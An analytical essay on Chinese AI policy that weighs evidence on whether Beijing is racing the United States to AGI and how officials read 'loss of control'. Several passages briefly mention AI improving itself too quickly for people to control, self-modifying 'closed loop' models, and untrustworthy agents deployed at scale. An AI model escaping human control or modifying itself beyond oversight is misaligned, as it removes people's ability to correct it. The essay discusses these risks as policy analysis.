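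Analysts can get around these problems by watching how state media and lower officials later interpret a phrase. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", gives an example. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, a People's Daily article that referred to the meeting explained the term as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that planned data centres of only 1,024 chips. Whatever the Politburo had meant, officials did not interpret the phrase as an order to build superhuman AI.

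Officials seem to have understood "loss of control" in two ways. The May 2026 guidelines on agents mention it alongside poisoned data and software flaws, so there it probably refers to malfunctions and attacks. Four months later, Framework 3.0 raised the possibility of AI that improves too quickly for people to control.

### Is China racing to build the most capable AI?

Many analysts think Beijing mainly wants to use AI widely and isn't racing the United States to build the most powerful model. If they are right, Xi could warn about loss of control with little risk to his own plans, because those plans don't depend much on building such a model.

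The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and says Beijing puts long-term development first. The Skeptic also comes out ahead in ChinaTalk's debate on whether China is racing to AGI, arguing that the government had no central AGI project and that no investor was betting on a giant cluster of chips. The Skeptic adds that regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its ERNIE chatbot to the public, which a government in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

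Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies competing to get more out of limited computing power, to win users around the world by giving models away, and to build AI into phones, cars and robots. Schaefer thinks the preference for long-term development over a sprint helps explain Beijing's tighter rules and its hard line on imports of Nvidia chips.

Several heads of Chinese AI companies talk differently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal, and Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years. The Skeptic replies that Amazon alone spent about $78 billion in 2024.

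Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, for example, quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.AI, on a "closed loop" in which a model acts in the world, learns from the result and modifies itself.

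Another objection is that China may be racing as fast as it can. Brookings accepts that American chip controls and a shortage of money forced Chinese companies to concentrate on efficiency. Their focus on efficiency therefore doesn't show that they would rather not race. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but nobody gathered them together. That suggests investors and officials did not believe strongly enough in AGI to try.

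Some observers also see the government itself as more competitive than the adoption argument suggests. Triolo summed up Xi's April 2025 remarks as "game on for AI supremacy", because Xi wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software. Costigan thought policymakers would support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safeguards. She rejected the idea that the Party would forbid it out of fear of losing control. In September 2026 Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

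The adoption argument describes the government's policy better than it describes the ambitions of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. It may also be going out of date. ChinaTalk said in early 2025 that it would reconsider if the state or major investors began to centralise resources and change their tone. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, Graylin reports, and its value depends partly on expected state backing. The minister of state security has called for a nationwide mobilisation of resources. Both are steps in the direction ChinaTalk described, though neither amounts to a national project to build AGI.

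CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but warns that the contrast hides the more basic question of whether China can spread AI through its economy.

Widespread use of AI could create its own risks of losing control. Thorbecke points out that Chinese companies are putting far more resources into agents, and that even users without technical skills rushed to try OpenClaw. Liang says in a co-written paper that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Millions of moderately capable agents in phones, factories and government offices could do a lot of damage even if none came close to the world's most powerful AI.
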